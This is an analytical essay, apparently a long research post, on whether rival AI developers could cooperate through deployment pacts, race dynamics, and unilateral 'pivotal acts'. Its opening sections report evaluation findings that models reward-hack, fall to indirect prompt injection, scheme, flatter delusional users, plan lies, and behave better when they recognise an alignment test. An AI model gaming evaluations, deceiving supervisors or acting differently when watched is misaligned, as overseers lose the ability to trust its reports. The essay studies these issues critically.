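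More recent results also show that the best system depends on the test. The security start-up Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' models. In its test of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a rate of 0.8%. But two of Google's models came first in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Developers in a pact to deploy the most aligned system might therefore choose OpenAI's or Google's, depending on which test they gave more weight.

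Developers would have to agree on how to weight the results before they saw them, because afterwards each would know which weights favoured its own system. They might find it easier to agree on a few failures that would rule a system out, such as lying to its supervisors about sabotage, and to rank only the remaining systems.

Another problem is that a system may behave better because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, spontaneously concluded that they were in an alignment test, and it acknowledged that this makes the results harder to interpret. Reading a model's reasoning may help a judge, but more with some models than with others. OpenAI's o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4 often avoided words connected with deception while doing much the same thing. Anthropic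 couldn't use tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

In the toy model, suppose firm 2's system recognises tests and so scores 0.25 too high, while firm 1's does not. If the judge doesn't know this, the gain from deploying the apparent winner falls from 11% to 7%. If the score is 0.5 too high, the pact does 6% worse than always deploying firm 1's system. An error that affects every system equally would leave the ranking unchanged, though it could still let a dangerous system through. But selection favours whichever system is best at looking aligned, and a very capable misaligned system might be extremely good at this.

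### How independent is each developer's luck?

If all developers train their systems in much the same way, the systems may fail in the same way. The 2025 results show some sign of this. Bowman and colleagues found that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, sometimes even when the users appeared delusional. In OpenAI's scheming tests there was "almost no difference between providers", although OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios to catch scheming by its own smaller reasoning models.

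However, models from the same company differed a good deal. Both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming at each company came from reasoning models. This suggests that something besides a company's general approach to safety affects the result, as Lifland and Siegmann's argument requires. That could be luck or a difference in training that the company understands, but six models are too few to tell which.

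If luck varies this much within a company, a developer could get some of the benefit of a pact on its own by training two systems in different ways and deploying the better one. In the toy model, two independent attempts by firm 1 give a gain of 31%, compared with 11% from adding firm 2's single attempt. Real attempts by the same company would be less independent because they would share staff and ideas, and training a frontier system twice is expensive. But Magma ought to compare the pact with this option as well as with deploying the first system it builds.

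Lifland and Siegmann's plan also includes helping other developers with alignment, which could raise or lower the gain from choosing between systems. If Magma's help makes firm 2 as good as firm 1, the gain could rise from 11% to 31%. But if Magma helps by handing over its own methods, both systems may fail for the same reasons. If the firms are equally good but have the same luck more than about 63% of the time, the gain falls below the original 11%. Magma might do better to share tests and lists of known failures than its full training method. Lifland and Siegmann assumed that the firms would cooperate without sharing code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which would help keep their attempts separate.

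### Who would judge?

Rival developers have the expertise to test each other's systems, but also a reason to find fault with them. Ehsan points out that a rival also learns where the model's safeguards fail, and may be able to use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Ehsan adds that a developer may prefer not to receive written warnings, because they could count against it in court if it ignores them and something goes wrong.

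An independent evaluator would avoid some of these problems if it had similar access to every company's system. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will be able to examine some unreleased models for signs that they could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR had assessed Anthropic in October, but that assessment was about how much AI was speeding up research, so the two pieces of work don't show which company's system is more aligned.

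Developers may also prevent evaluators from comparing rival systems. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes discussions about barring evaluators who are embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but it would stop anyone from studying two rival systems closely during the months when the parties to a pact had to choose between them. The companies had also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said it normally redacts confidential information.

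The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't create a common judge either. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of December. Auditors for different companies might use different tests and standards, so their reports could all be accurate and still not provide a usable ranking.

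A shared industry body might be able to judge which system is most aligned. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies want to set it up without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could run the same tests on every member's system. But its members would be funding it, even though its verdict might mean that one of them should give up the most valuable product it had ever made.

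### What if more than one system is deployed?

The calculations so far assume that only one system matters. In late 2026 several companies have powerful systems in use at once, and each replaces its models every few months. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 results, both had released newer models than the ones they tested.

If several transformative systems are in use, the value of choosing the best one depends on how they affect each other. At one extreme, the most aligned system protects everyone from the others. In the toy model, firms 1 and 2 can then both deploy and still get the full 1.206, without a pact or even a judge who can tell which system is better.

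At the other extreme, the least aligned system determines the outcome, perhaps because it is easier to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. If both firms deploy, the expected value is only 0.523, so a pact that keeps the worse system out of use more than doubles it. But this only works if nobody else deploys. Suppose a third firm, no better at alignment than firm 2, deploys outside the pact. If only firm 1 and the third firm would have deployed without a pact, choosing the better of the first two systems adds 0.042 to the expected value, compared with 0.123 without the third firm. Lifland doubted that defence would have the advantage against misaligned AI. If he is right, Magma has a stronger reason to want a pact, but the pact has to include the careless developers.

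## Do cooperative goals make a race safer, and do rivals want to slow down?

Developers outside a deployment pact could deploy whatever they liked. They also put pressure on everyone else to be less careful before deployment, because a company that spends six extra months on safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't. If developers minded less about losing to each other, they might skip less safety work. That would give Magma a practical reason to adopt a cooperative goal and to want its rivals to adopt one too.

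### How enmity makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of a disaster for everybody.

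Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much worse it thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, which is part of what makes a goal cooperative. A team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams could hate each other even more than this, but they leave that case aside.)

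Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety just below s − L. The follower has two options:

- If it overtakes, its AI has a chance of about s − L of being safe, so overtaking is worth s − L.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI has a chance s of being safe, and the follower values that at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).

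The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of L/e at most, or complete safety if L/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
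| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row. It gives up safety only because it knows that the follower would otherwise overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity, e, enters this derivation. If Magma is ahead and stops caring who wins, but its rival still dreads a Magma victory, Magma can't take more precautions than before, at least while it is determined to stay ahead. Magma's cooperative goal helps only if the rival believes Magma has it. The rival might be less afraid of losing if it were confident that Magma would share the benefits and leave existing governments in charge.

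Magma could also be willing to lose, a case that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the rival's enmity is 1, Magma's lead is 0.2, and Magma insists on complete safety. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk of disaster is about 20%, compared with 80% if Magma cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. Magma prefers losing if its enmity is below 0.75, because the rival's victory with 0.8 safety is then worth more to it than its own victory with 0.2. The rival needn't like Magma for this to work, but it has to believe that Magma won't speed up at the last moment. If it suspects otherwise, it has a reason to cut its own safety further.

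### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nobody has fixed the size of the lead in advance. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much in the race as the largest possible difference in capability. Their formulas then give:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
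|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. More teams increase it here, since a leader with four pursuers is more likely to have one close behind. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and all five are unlikely to be weak.

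The most surprising result is that the race is safer when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they can't respond to a rival close behind them. It is less clear whether the race is safer if teams know only their own capability or everyone's. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33% if they know only their own and 42% if they know everyone's, but the order is reversed in the table at e = 0.5.

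This complicates the case for developers being more open. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publish estimates of how much of their research AI can do, which helps the public see what is coming but also helps each company judge how close the other is. A deployment pact requires openness about alignment rather than capability, but a company can hardly let a rival test its best system without showing how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They expect outsiders to have little control over what teams know, and see more promise in encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries or adopt common aims.

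### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers would both be better off if both held back than if both raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions made by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and rationally put their own survival first. If so, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack its rival's project before it is finished. A system able to defeat every army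 would also be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, which in the United States might end the democracy it was racing to protect.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one of the two states:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
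|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed quite a lot.

The threshold is low because racing alone is worth only 2 in the table. If it were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. The numbers are only illustrative, so the argument depends on whether winning alone would really be so unattractive.

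Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government could race while knowing the danger. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead. Magma faces the same choice between action risk and inaction risk.

Cooperation could be easier for companies than for states because companies may have less to fear from losing a race. A company that loses usually gives up money and influence rather than its country's independence. But cooperation could also be harder, because the winner's owners might become extraordinarily rich and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. Winning alone could therefore look much better to a company's board than it does in Katzke and Futerman's table.

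The race model allows for both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader takes every precaution. Overtaking is worth 0.8 to the follower, and staying behind is worth 1 − e, where e is the follower's enmity. A follower with enmity 0.1 gets 0.9 by staying behind, so the leader can take every precaution if it trusts the follower to stay there. A follower with enmity 0.5 gets only 0.5 by staying behind, and will overtake even a perfectly careful leader. A shift towards cooperative goals could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which promises and inspections have a better chance of solving.

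### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, go into more detail about what makes companies cooperate. They were all at OpenAI, and they put the conditions that OpenAI's article lists into a formula. It is rational for a company to cooperate, by spending enough on safety, if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners while the other cooperates, and d if both cut corners.

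Each of the five conditions changes one of these quantities. To compare them, we can start with invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 9 and d = 1, for which a company needs to be 50% confident in the other:

| Condition | Example of a change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: the company expects others to cooperate | p rises | Still 50%, but the company is more likely to have it |
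| Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | a rises from 10 to 12 | 25% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: cheating a cooperative rival gains little | c falls from 9 to 6 | 20% |
| Shared downside: everyone suffers if all cut corners | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

A company can improve several of these at once. For example, if it publishes credible evidence of its safety work, rivals may trust it more and invest more in safety themselves, which gives it a reason to trust them. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness is useful, since one misunderstanding could otherwise start a cycle of retaliation.

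Other industries rely heavily on regulation, liability and customers to make cheating less attractive. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also want to get to market quickly, don't generally compete by neglecting safety. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers, and often regulators, can't easily tell how safe a model is, and a company has little reason to worry about lawsuits over a disaster that costs far more than it could pay.

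Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a company that cheats has a better chance of taking first place. The threat of retaliation discourages cheating, unless very fast progress puts the cheater so far ahead that no one can retaliate. On the other hand, the race may have no finish line, or being first may be worth less than people think, because latecomers can copy what worked and avoid what didn't. Askell and colleagues leave these possibilities open but focus on the more pessimistic case.

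They also assume that many AI companies would prefer to build safer systems if their competitors did the same. Without that preference, companies that race are doing what they want.

### What happened in simulated races

No real race to transformative AI has been completed, but people have simulated one many times in a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. They negotiate in public, take some actions in secret, and spend their resources on capability or safety. A dice roll usually determines whether the final AI is safe, and teams that have done more safety research get better odds.

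*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents the three main facilitators' reflections on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks and had spent much of the game warning governments about them. Companies typically put most of their effort into capability and rushed to add the missing safety work at the end.

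Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the final AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and would explain how easy cheating was given the effort put into inspections. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity tried to cheat. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until all the safety research is done, but secretly keeps advancing them.

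The games offer some support for the idea that the follower's enmity is what counts. In quite a few of them, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The facilitators concluded that a state in this position would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected other states' independence after the race. Such a treaty reduces enmity because it makes losing less terrible. After years of running the games, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, had become more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states kept their autonomy.

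However, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and things went badly if any of them failed. The race model has only one winner, so it leaves out this danger.

The results are weak evidence about how real companies would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied mostly on the facilitators' memories, and had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. Players face no real harm if they lose the final dice roll, so they may take more risks than an executive whose family would be in danger. Real developers have delayed some models over safety. But the players raced even though they had no shareholders or rivals' salaries to worry about. In the games that went well, players usually recognized the danger early, spent years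 building trust, and made agreements with strict inspection.

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that too many of the people involved in the AI race don't want to slow down, so he doesn't think the race is mainly a failure to coordinate. Some don't believe in the risks. Others may be willing to accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expected Anthropic's competitors to be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who wanted to be at the frontier.

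He then imagined that everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies. He thought that progress would slow slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would work on it, and that the overall effect would be bad.

This is also a reply to the moral argument that a developer shouldn't race because it would be terrible if everybody did. Karnofsky accepts that reasoning for cases like littering, where many people are in the same position and think similarly. But he sees little or no correlation between his decision to leave the race and anyone else's. He compares staying in the race to fighting off a pack of tigers, which doesn't count as betraying them in a prisoner's dilemma.

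A small change to the race model shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower assumes that its AI will work however few precautions it takes. Winning is then worth 1 to it, and a safe victory by the leader is worth 1 − e, where e is the follower's enmity. With any enmity, it will therefore drop every precaution to win. The leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than its lead, L. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% even if the follower's enmity is 0.01, which is the same risk as with a well-informed follower whose enmity is 1.

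The follower doesn't have to ignore the risk completely. In the next table, the lead and the follower's enmity are both 0.2, which would allow complete safety if the follower judged the risk correctly. Instead, it underestimates the chance of disaster from both AIs:

| Share of the real risk that the follower sees | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 11% |
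| 80% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 50% or less | 0.2 | 80% |

Friendly rivals can therefore be very dangerous if they are too optimistic. Askell and colleagues similarly warned that less cautious companies would see less harm in cheating, and that careful companies would then trust them less.

Karnofsky's objection also changes the advice to a leader that is willing to lose. Standing aside reduced the risk from 80% to 20% when the follower understood the danger and gave up only as much safety as it needed to win. A follower that ignores the danger has no reason to take any precautions, so disaster could be certain if the leader stood aside. If the leader stays ahead with a safety of 0.2, there is still a 20% chance of a good outcome. This is roughly the situation in which Karnofsky thinks a careful company should compete.

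It also resembles the story any ambitious company would like to tell about its rivals. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, and his prediction of what would happen if careful people left is a judgement, not the result of a study. He is probably right that some developers care less about the risk than Anthropic does. Better evidence could persuade a developer that underestimates the risk, and the table suggests that even a modest correction to its estimate would help. But a developer that knowingly accepts the risk would need a stronger reason to stop, and Karnofsky himself sees no way to make the risk low without government policy.

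### What developers said in 2026

About a year later, several of the people Karnofsky had been talking about said they did want to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress and more oversight. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

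They returned to the subject on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes a second essay in which Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and audits, and to give the government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

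Altman and Brockman came close to describing a coordination problem. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI wants the industry to agree on common safety rules because a careful company would otherwise lose to competitors who ignore the risks. If OpenAI means this, it is at least partly the kind of company that would slow down if others did, which Karnofsky doubted was common.

But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it would like everyone else to slow down and loses little by calling for it. The proposals could also benefit the companies that made them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. UA.News also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that investors would more easily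 see how AI companies could profit if they stopped spending billions on an endless race. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He argues that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public and most people are already wary of the industry.

A selfish reason to slow down can still support cooperation. If a slower race is more profitable for all the leading companies, they have the shared upside that Askell and colleagues were looking for. But a selfish reason is less reliable than a cooperative goal, because a company that slows down to save money may speed up again when a breakthrough makes the next model cheap to build.

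Other people with a lot of influence over the race didn't want it to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman. Nvidia sells chips for building AI, so fewer new models could mean fewer orders. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's resistance among the main obstacles to slowing down, along with profit and competition at home and abroad. It describes the White House as supporting rapid development because it doesn't want to lose America's lead over China. Huang and Trump don't build frontier models themselves, but they could help a developer that wants to ignore the others. All the executives who called for restraint work for American-owned companies, so their statements are little evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

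### What developers did

Huamani and Chan point out that the companies could have slowed down without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic did so to some extent. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may not have been reacting to the delay, because a stockbroker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day, but the delay had no obvious immediate cost. Anthropic's exposure, in Askell and colleagues' terms, may have been lower than people feared, though a longer delay could cost more.

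Collective action was slower. The companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, and private talks about a new safety body had already begun when their leaders went public, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). But Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement, and models kept getting more powerful.

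The companies may still have been serious despite all of this. An agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether it would be allowed. The companies also faced internal pressure to slow down. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Karnofsky's picture of companies full of people eager to race doesn't fit these employees very well.

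His objection is still important because one careless follower is enough to limit how safe the leaders can be. Suppose a careful rival is 0.05 behind Magma and a careless one, which ignores the risk, is 0.4 behind. If the careful rival's enmity is 1, Magma's safety can be only 0.05. If its enmity falls to 0.05, Magma could be completely safe if this were its only rival, but the careless developer still limits Magma's safety to 0.4. Cooperation between the two careful companies cuts the risk of disaster only from 95% to 60%. If both slow down so much that the careless developer halves the gap, the risk goes back up to 80%.

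A legal minimum would affect the careless developer whatever it believed. If the law required every developer to have a safety of at least 0.3, Magma could raise its own to 0.7, and the risk would fall from 60% to 30%. Amodei reached a similar conclusion in his second essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and an American law could not by itself bind a careless developer in another country.

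## What is the case for acting alone?

If laws and agreements can't stop a careless developer in time, Magma's leaders may decide that they have to do it themselves. They needn't be greedy to think so. They might only want to protect people, including the rivals they would overrule. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Other developers will soon be able to build AI that could cause a catastrophe, and one of them will cause it.
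2. Agreements to prevent this will come too late, or somebody will break them.
3. A developer with a lead can stop the others, or stay far enough ahead to protect everyone, without causing the catastrophe itself.
4. It will use its position well afterwards.

A simple model shows how the premises fit together. Let N be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts alone, and let S be the chance that a developer acting alone succeeds and then behaves well. If we count a permanent abuse of power as a catastrophe too, acting alone is the better bet when S is greater than 1 − N. With invented numbers:

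| | Some hope for agreements | Little hope for agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival causes a catastrophe if nothing stops it | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that agreements don't stop it | 70% | 90% |
| N | 56% | 85.5% |
| Chance of a good outcome if nobody acts alone | 44% | 14.5% |
| Chance that the leader can stop the others safely | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it then behaves well | 60% | 60% |
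| S | 30% | 30% |

The leader is equally capable and trustworthy in both columns, but should act alone only in the right-hand one. Someone who puts N at 99% should prefer even a plan with a 2% chance of working. So the most drastic plans tend to appeal to very pessimistic people, even if they doubt the plans will work.

### The pivotal act

The extreme version of acting alone is the pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects that two years after the leading developer has an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one too. If the big companies all hold back, they only gain time, because better chips and algorithms let weaker and weaker groups build such a system. In his view, the leader therefore has to use its AI to stop everyone else before many others catch up.

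His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips that train and run most AI systems. Tiny machines would find and destroy them worldwide. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it because it slightly overstates how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else. He also denies that an AI weak enough to be safe could do so. For example, an AI that posted well-informed arguments on social media might improve public debate, but it wouldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

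Yudkowsky's argument is weak support for acting alone, because he thinks a company that tried it would almost certainly fail. He would settle for an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't think current methods are on course to produce one. In the model, his N is close to 100% and his S is close to zero. His argument is about how difficult alignment is, and it gives Magma little reason to think that it could succeed.

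Burning the chips once wouldn't be enough either, because governments could rebuild the factories. They would also regard the company that had attacked them as an enemy. Magma would have to keep them from rebuilding for years and probably defend itself against their armies. It would then be acting more or less as a world government, whatever its original intentions.

### Could a leader get that far ahead?

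To hold off every government, Magma would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. It could gain one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose research ability doubles at regular intervals and Magma is always six months ahead of its nearest rival:

| Time for research ability to double | Magma's ability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
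| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead is commercially useful at the slowest rate of progress, but at the fastest it might leave the rival helpless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader would get so far ahead. Perhaps no single improvement would be decisive, so the leader might need to be many steps ahead of its rival. Catching up is often easier than leading, because a follower can train its own system on the leader's answers or steal the leader's model. The paper rates AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. If theft cuts Magma's lead to one month, its advantage in the bottom row falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of two.

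A rival state could also sabotage or bomb Magma's data centres before it was too late to stop Magma. Even if none did, Magma would have to turn its research into weapons and produce them in large numbers, and factories and robots may improve much more slowly than software. Very fast progress also makes Magma more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case Magma wouldn't hold the advantage.

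These are reasons to doubt premise 3, but they don't disprove it. A sufficiently capable AI might improve its owner's security before anyone could steal it, and a state that didn't know how far ahead Magma was might not attack in time. But premise 3 is still demanding, because Magma has to move fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else, keep its model secret, and still do enough alignment work to trust the system with the most dangerous task anyone has attempted.

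### Keeping a lead to spend on safety

A milder plan, like the one Karnofsky gave Magma, is to stay ahead and use the lead for safety work before deploying. Magma still has to judge for itself when its AI is safe, but it needs a lead of months rather than control of the world.

A developer that speeds up to increase its lead may end up with less time for research overall. Suppose Magma would finish its system in 36 months and its nearest rival in 42. Magma buys more computing power and finishes in 30 months, but the rival notices and speeds up too, finishing in 38. Magma's lead grows from six months to eight, so it has two more months to study the finished system but six fewer months to prepare for it. This is worthwhile only if a month of research on the finished system is worth more than three months of earlier research.

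People who favour racing have grounds to think it might help alignment research. The finished system is what researchers need to align, and it could do some of the research itself. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers would then learn less from each generation before the dangerous one arrives.

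A lead that Magma already has is therefore worth more than one it has to race for. Magma could also slow its rivals down, which would lengthen its lead without bringing its own deadline forward.

### Should democracies keep a lead?

Amodei applied this idea to countries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), some months before his September essay calling for a slower pace. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as a human. If one state's military controlled them and no other state had anything similar, he found it hard to see how the other states could defend themselves.

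He worried most about China, because it combined strong AI research with an authoritarian government and a high-tech surveillance state. He wasn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attack by a state with much better AI. Such a state might use its AI to find enemy submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Since AI can help to build better AI, it might also be impossible to catch up with whoever got ahead. He also thought a balance of power wouldn't be enough, because each autocracy could still use its AI to repress its own people.

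Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He proposed instead to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He believed China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, so without them it would progress more slowly, and the democracies could use the extra time to build AI more carefully. Industry standards and regulation would govern the race between the democracies' own companies.

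The plan depends on those common rules. If China is three years behind but five American companies are within three months of one another, none can spend more than three months on extra safety without losing first place. A national lead gives a company time only if its domestic rivals also slow down. So the democracies would act without China's consent, but their developers would have to cooperate closely with each other. At the time, Amodei acknowledged that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures.

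His argument gives little support to a company that wants to hold power itself. He listed AI companies among the actors he was worried about, after China, democracies with strong AI industries, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He wanted companies to consider public promises not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for political propaganda. He also wanted limits on democracies, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, because a handful of officials could operate AI weapons without anyone else's cooperation. He was arguing for a lead with checks on whoever holds it, and without those checks premise 4 depends on the character of a few people.

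Chinese leaders would also see the plan differently. Amodei wanted a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, with intelligence services that used AI to weaken them from the inside. He raised the possibility that autocracy would become an unacceptable form of government. He may be right, but a Chinese leader who believed him would be more afraid of losing, and in the race model a follower with more to fear takes more risks. For the plan to work, chip controls would have to slow China by more than that fear speeds it up.

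### What the intention does before anyone acts

The plan to stop rivals by force can do damage long before Magma has an AI that can carry it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that a company known to be planning a pivotal act would frighten everyone else. Other developers would worry that the company might destroy the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to move first, perhaps with a pivotal act of their own.

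The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other firms' property and ignore national borders. Critch thinks this should worry its chief executive. Employees who would do that to strangers for the greater good may have their own ideas of what that is, and one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

The earlier model can include these effects. Suppose N is 80% and S is 30%, so acting alone seems to raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. But Magma may never get far enough ahead to try. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting there, and that if it doesn't, its rivals' fear will have raised N to 90%. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, which is the same as without the plan, even though S is still 30%.

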